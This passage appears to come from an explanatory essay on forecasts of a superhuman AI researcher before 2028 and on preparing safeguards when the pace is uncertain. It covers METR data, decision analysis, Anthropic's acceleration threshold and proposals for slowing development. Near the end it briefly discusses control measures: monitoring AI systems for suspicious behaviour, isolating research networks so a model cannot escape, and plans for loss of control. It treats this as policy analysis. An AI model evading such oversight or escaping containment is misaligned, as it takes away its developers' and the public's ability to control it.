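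The methods' agreement is less convincing than it looks because they rely on much of the same evidence. Most of them use data from Anthropic, METR's estimate or both. If Anthropic's progress was temporarily fast, they would all give dates that are too early. One method also relies on the staff reports that METR considers weak evidence.

The last row needs the most caution. Lifland and colleagues' model simulates many possible futures under different assumptions. For this forecast, they kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. This applies Bayes' rule as if that uncertain estimate were a fact. It also relies on a small and unusual set of simulated futures. When something happens that had a probability of less than 4% in a model, the model's assumptions may be wrong in a way that selecting among its simulated futures cannot correct. Lifland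 and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach a firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

The direction of the change still seems right. A speed-up of 1.7 times occurred about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, and a forecaster who thought such an early speed-up very unlikely should revise her forecast substantially. Revising it several times is not a fault in itself, but if she could predict that her next revision would be towards earlier dates, she should already have made it.

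The size of the change is harder to justify from public evidence. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 80% if the speed-up is real and 25% if it is not. The overall chance is then 50% using the 45% from the earlier example, or 37% using the discounted 22%. *Quickly, There's No Time* similarly puts the chance below 50% "but not so far under 50%". To conclude that the event is clearly likely, a reader would need either more trust in the hidden evidence or a higher estimate before the report came out.

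The data from OpenAI and Google are another reason for caution. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* forecast overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. A constant 100-fold gap is fewer than seven doublings, so it would delay the forecast by only about two years at METR's latest rate. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be more serious because it would mean that the predicted growth rate is also wrong.

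The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If a serious slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would cut the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 60% to 15%, the overall probability is about 47%. Someone could therefore accept the forecast and still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

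### How far current forecasts differ

Other forecasters give much later dates, but they often mean something different by advanced AI. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has one question about "weakly general" AI, which must pass language and mathematics tests and learn an old video game. Its question about the first general AI system has harder criteria, which include assembling a complicated model car with a robot.

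The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Its 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as AI that does better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a major slowdown |
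| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The dates in the last two rows assume that AGI comes before 2100. The institute's experts gave that a median chance of 80%, so their median date of 2050 implies roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by then, and their unconditional median would be later. They answered about six months before METR's report, so the table doesn't show how they would respond to it.

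Different definitions and dates explain only part of the gap. TED-AI and the institute's AGI are both demanding standards for mental work, yet the forecasts are about two decades apart. Individual forecasters also disagree widely. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Mother Jones reports that even most people who mainly fear an AI takeover expect such extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

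Someone who doesn't know whom to believe should combine the forecasts' probabilities for a fixed date, because averaging their predicted years would hide the chance of an early arrival. Suppose she gives AI Futures a 25% chance of being broadly right and takes 50% as its estimate for TED-AI before 2028. She puts the chance at 2% if AI Futures is wrong. Her overall probability is then 14%, even though she thinks the later forecasts are three times as likely to be right.

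## Preparing when the speed is unknown

A 14% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 may be reason enough to act, even though the scenario is unlikely. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. But safeguards against dangerous AI could take years to build, whereas insurance takes effect within days, so the decision to act depends on when the work has to start as well as how likely the scenario is.

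### When the work has to start

At METR's three doubling times, AI would reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours in 20, 30 or 45 months. Suppose AI at this level would be dangerous without a safeguard that takes 18 months to build.

| AI reaches 2,000 hours in | Time left before work must start | If work starts in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 2 months | 4 months late |
| 30 months | 12 months | 6 months to spare |
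| 45 months | 27 months | 21 months to spare |

A government that planned for the average of the three dates, about 32 months, would think it could wait 14 months. Its safeguard would then be a year late in the fastest case and almost two months late in the middle one.

Work on a safeguard can't wait for better evidence either. After two months, a 16-hour time horizon would have grown to about 26, 22 or 20 hours, depending on the rate of growth. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and a measurement that imprecise couldn't distinguish between these rates. After a year, the horizon would be about 275, 110 or 58 hours. The difference would be much clearer by then, but in the fastest case a safeguard started then would be ten months late.

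Even a small chance of fast progress can justify starting early. Suppose a safeguard costs $12 billion if work starts now and $10 billion if it starts in a year, when engineers will know more about the AI they are protecting against. Without it, dangerous AI would do $100 billion of damage. Waiting saves $2 billion, but the safeguard would come too late in the fastest case, so starting now is better if that case has more than a 2% chance.

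The 18 months is uncertain too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal the company set in February. It wanted an internal method that found jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by 1 January 2027, but finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months instead of ten and a half. Much of that method is automated, so similar safeguards may get quicker to build as AI improves, but Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years.

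### Measures that work at several speeds

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, described a method for such problems, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with the possible measures and simulate each one in hundreds or thousands of futures. They search for the conditions under which it fails, and then try to improve it. They want a measure that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Analysts more usually give each possible future a probability and choose the measure with the best average result.

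One way to compare measures is by regret, which is how much more a measure costs in a given future than the best choice for that future. The table uses the costs from the example above, in billions of dollars. It adds a third option, in which every developer stops until the safeguard is ready. This option costs $10 billion for the safeguard and $30 billion in lost benefits.

| | 20 months | 30 months | 45 months | Largest regret |
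|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Start in a year | 110 | 10 | 10 | 98 |
| Stop development | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

Starting work on the safeguard now is the robust choice, but it fails if the AI arrives in less than 18 months, if the work overruns by more than two months in the fastest case, or if the safeguard doesn't work. Stopping development fails if some developers secretly continue.

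Zvi applies a similar test to plans for superintelligence. He rejects any plan that would take too long if superintelligence arrived in 2027, and any that assumes 2027 and has no fallback if it arrives later. He hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

Critics object that robust decision making can hide judgements about probability. Suppose an analyst adds a future in which the AI arrives in six months. In that future, starting now would cost $112 billion, while stopping development would cost $40 billion. The largest regret from starting now rises to $72 billion, and stopping becomes the robust choice. Including the six-month future changed the result, even though the analyst never assigned it a probability.

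Defenders of the method reply that it uses probabilities at the end. Once analysts know the conditions under which a measure fails, they can ask how likely those conditions would have to be to change the choice. In this example, stopping development has the lower average cost if the six-month case is more than 28% likely. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 28%. This is a good reply, but the threshold depends on the assumed damage. If the damage were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the threshold would fall to about 0.3%.

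### The cost of a false alarm

Acting too late can be much worse than acting too early, because some harm is hard to reverse and defences often take longer than attacks. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must make a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person at a time.

Acting on a fast scenario that never comes can also do harm. Patients wait longer for treatments that AI would have helped to discover. Lawmakers may regulate the wrong thing. For example, a law that covered only the largest initial training runs would miss improvements from later training. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse its powers by slowing down every company except one it favours.

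The people who raised the alarm may also lose credibility. In early 1976, a swine flu virus killed an American army recruit, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and about 45 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because some of them had developed a rare form of paralysis. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more at the start than they had to. The government could have produced the vaccine first and decided later whether to use it.

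The same approach could make AI safeguards cheaper. A legislature could give a regulator staff and legal powers now, but allow it to use the strongest powers only when there is evidence of danger.

Even accurate warnings will often look like false alarms. If a forecaster correctly gives a disaster a 10% chance each year, there is a 59% chance that it won't happen in the first five years. She can protect her credibility somewhat by publishing the probability and saying in advance what would change it.

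### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

One way to avoid acting too early is to agree on a measurement that will trigger action. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once said the company would stop training if its models reached a dangerous level of ability and it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses in February 2026.

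Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by pointing out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Zvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them made future trust and coordination harder. A trigger is useful for planning only if others believe the company will act on it.

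The policy still has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. For this second route, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

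Anthropic's position changed quickly as it prepared to sell shares on the stock market.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August, risk report | AI progress has sped up, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October, stock-market filing | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November, revised filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it has missed an acceleration before |
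| 9 November, report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November, second revision | It has met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expects to build |

The last two positions are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other expected progress. The policy allows Anthropic to act on observed or expected acceleration. By 6 November, Cotra had concluded from METR's study that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had done so by 15 July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

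Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and regular tests of whether its models are trying to do what people intend. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

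A single cut-off is also a poor fit for such an uncertain measurement. METR's estimates fall above or below a factor of two, depending on the method. Anthropic could introduce some measures at 1.5 and stronger ones at 2, so that less would depend on any one cut-off.

### When progress is faster than the measuring

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to say so. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon doubles in about that time. Anthropic can avoid some of this delay by acting on its forecasts, but then other people have to trust them. Zinner notes that the company hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much they will speed up progress, or when.

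A trigger has to leave enough time to measure, decide and build the safeguard. The table shows how low the trigger must be if measuring and deciding take four months and the safeguard must be ready when the time horizon reaches 2,000 hours.

| Safeguard takes | Horizon doubles every | Work must start when the horizon reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 months | 3.6 months | 220 hours |
| 7.5 months | 1.8 months | 24 hours |
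| 18 months | 3.6 months | 29 hours |
| 18 months | 1.8 months | 25 minutes |

METR's latest figure is about 40 hours, so in three of the four cases it is already too late to wait for the trigger. A trigger works well for quick safeguards when progress is steady, but for slow safeguards it is better to start on a fixed date unless developers can show that progress has slowed. Under that rule, a late or ambiguous measurement would not delay the work.

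### The September proposals

In September, Chan and colleagues published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. Its authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they consider an explosion far from certain but expect little time to adjust if one begins. They therefore want governments to prepare in advance and activate stronger measures as evidence arrives.

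Their first priority is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Governments could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between human staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Companies would also report incidents and explain who decides when to give AI a larger role. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as American nuclear inspectors do at power stations. These measures cost little compared with stopping development and would be useful at any speed of progress.

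The second priority is to be able to slow or direct an explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest a limit on how fast capabilities may grow, safety conditions for continued development, and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. Some AI research would have to run on isolated networks, so that a model could not easily escape or send its work elsewhere. Governments would also work out how to verify an international agreement before they needed one, and make clear how they would respond if another country scaled up automated research.

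The third priority is to help society adapt. Governments would write emergency plans for cyberattacks, job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They would fund medical defences against AI-enabled biological attacks and learn to use AI safely in their own work. Citizens and other branches of government would get AI tools to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI by officials. Many of these measures would be useful even if progress were slow.

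A limit on capability growth is much harder to justify if progress is slow, because it delays useful AI. But if progress is fast, it would help more than any other proposal, because it gives every other safeguard more time.

### The dispute over slowing down

Amodei (2026) thinks governments should regulate the pace of AI, but on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects great benefits from powerful AI, believes that companies can build it safely, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace development.

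Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But six weeks is only about a twelfth of the time an 18-month safeguard needs.

Kokotajlo's team and Christiano want a much larger slowdown. The main argument against one company slowing down alone is that its rivals would overtake it. In its policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic warns that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The table shows how much time different slowdowns would gain in the 20-month case, assuming the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest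 rival and China is 6 to 12 months behind the United States, the range Mathur gives.

| Who slows to half speed | AI arrives in | Time left before an 18-month safeguard must start |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 months | 2 months |
| The leading company | 23 months | 5 months |
| All American companies | 26–32 months | 8–14 months |
| Everyone | 40 months | 22 months |

A company that slows down alone gains at most as much time as its lead over its rivals, unless they slow down too, which they may do if they depend on copying its methods. Once the lead is gone, less careful developers may be the ones who build dangerous AI. This risk is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but a much weaker one against a limit that applies to everyone and that governments can verify.

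Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that tight restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave everyone else with less practice at defending against it. Others worry that progress could be very fast when development resumed after a pause. If companies kept buying chips and their supply grew by 60% a year, they would have about 2.6 times as many after two years. To avoid this, a pause would also have to limit new chips. Political opposition in the United States is also strong. The Indian Express reports that both President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown.

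A speed limit would also need a measure of speed that regulators could check. In early December, Zvi reported that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to help pace development. But a company could keep its base models within such a limit and still make rapid progress through reinforcement learning.
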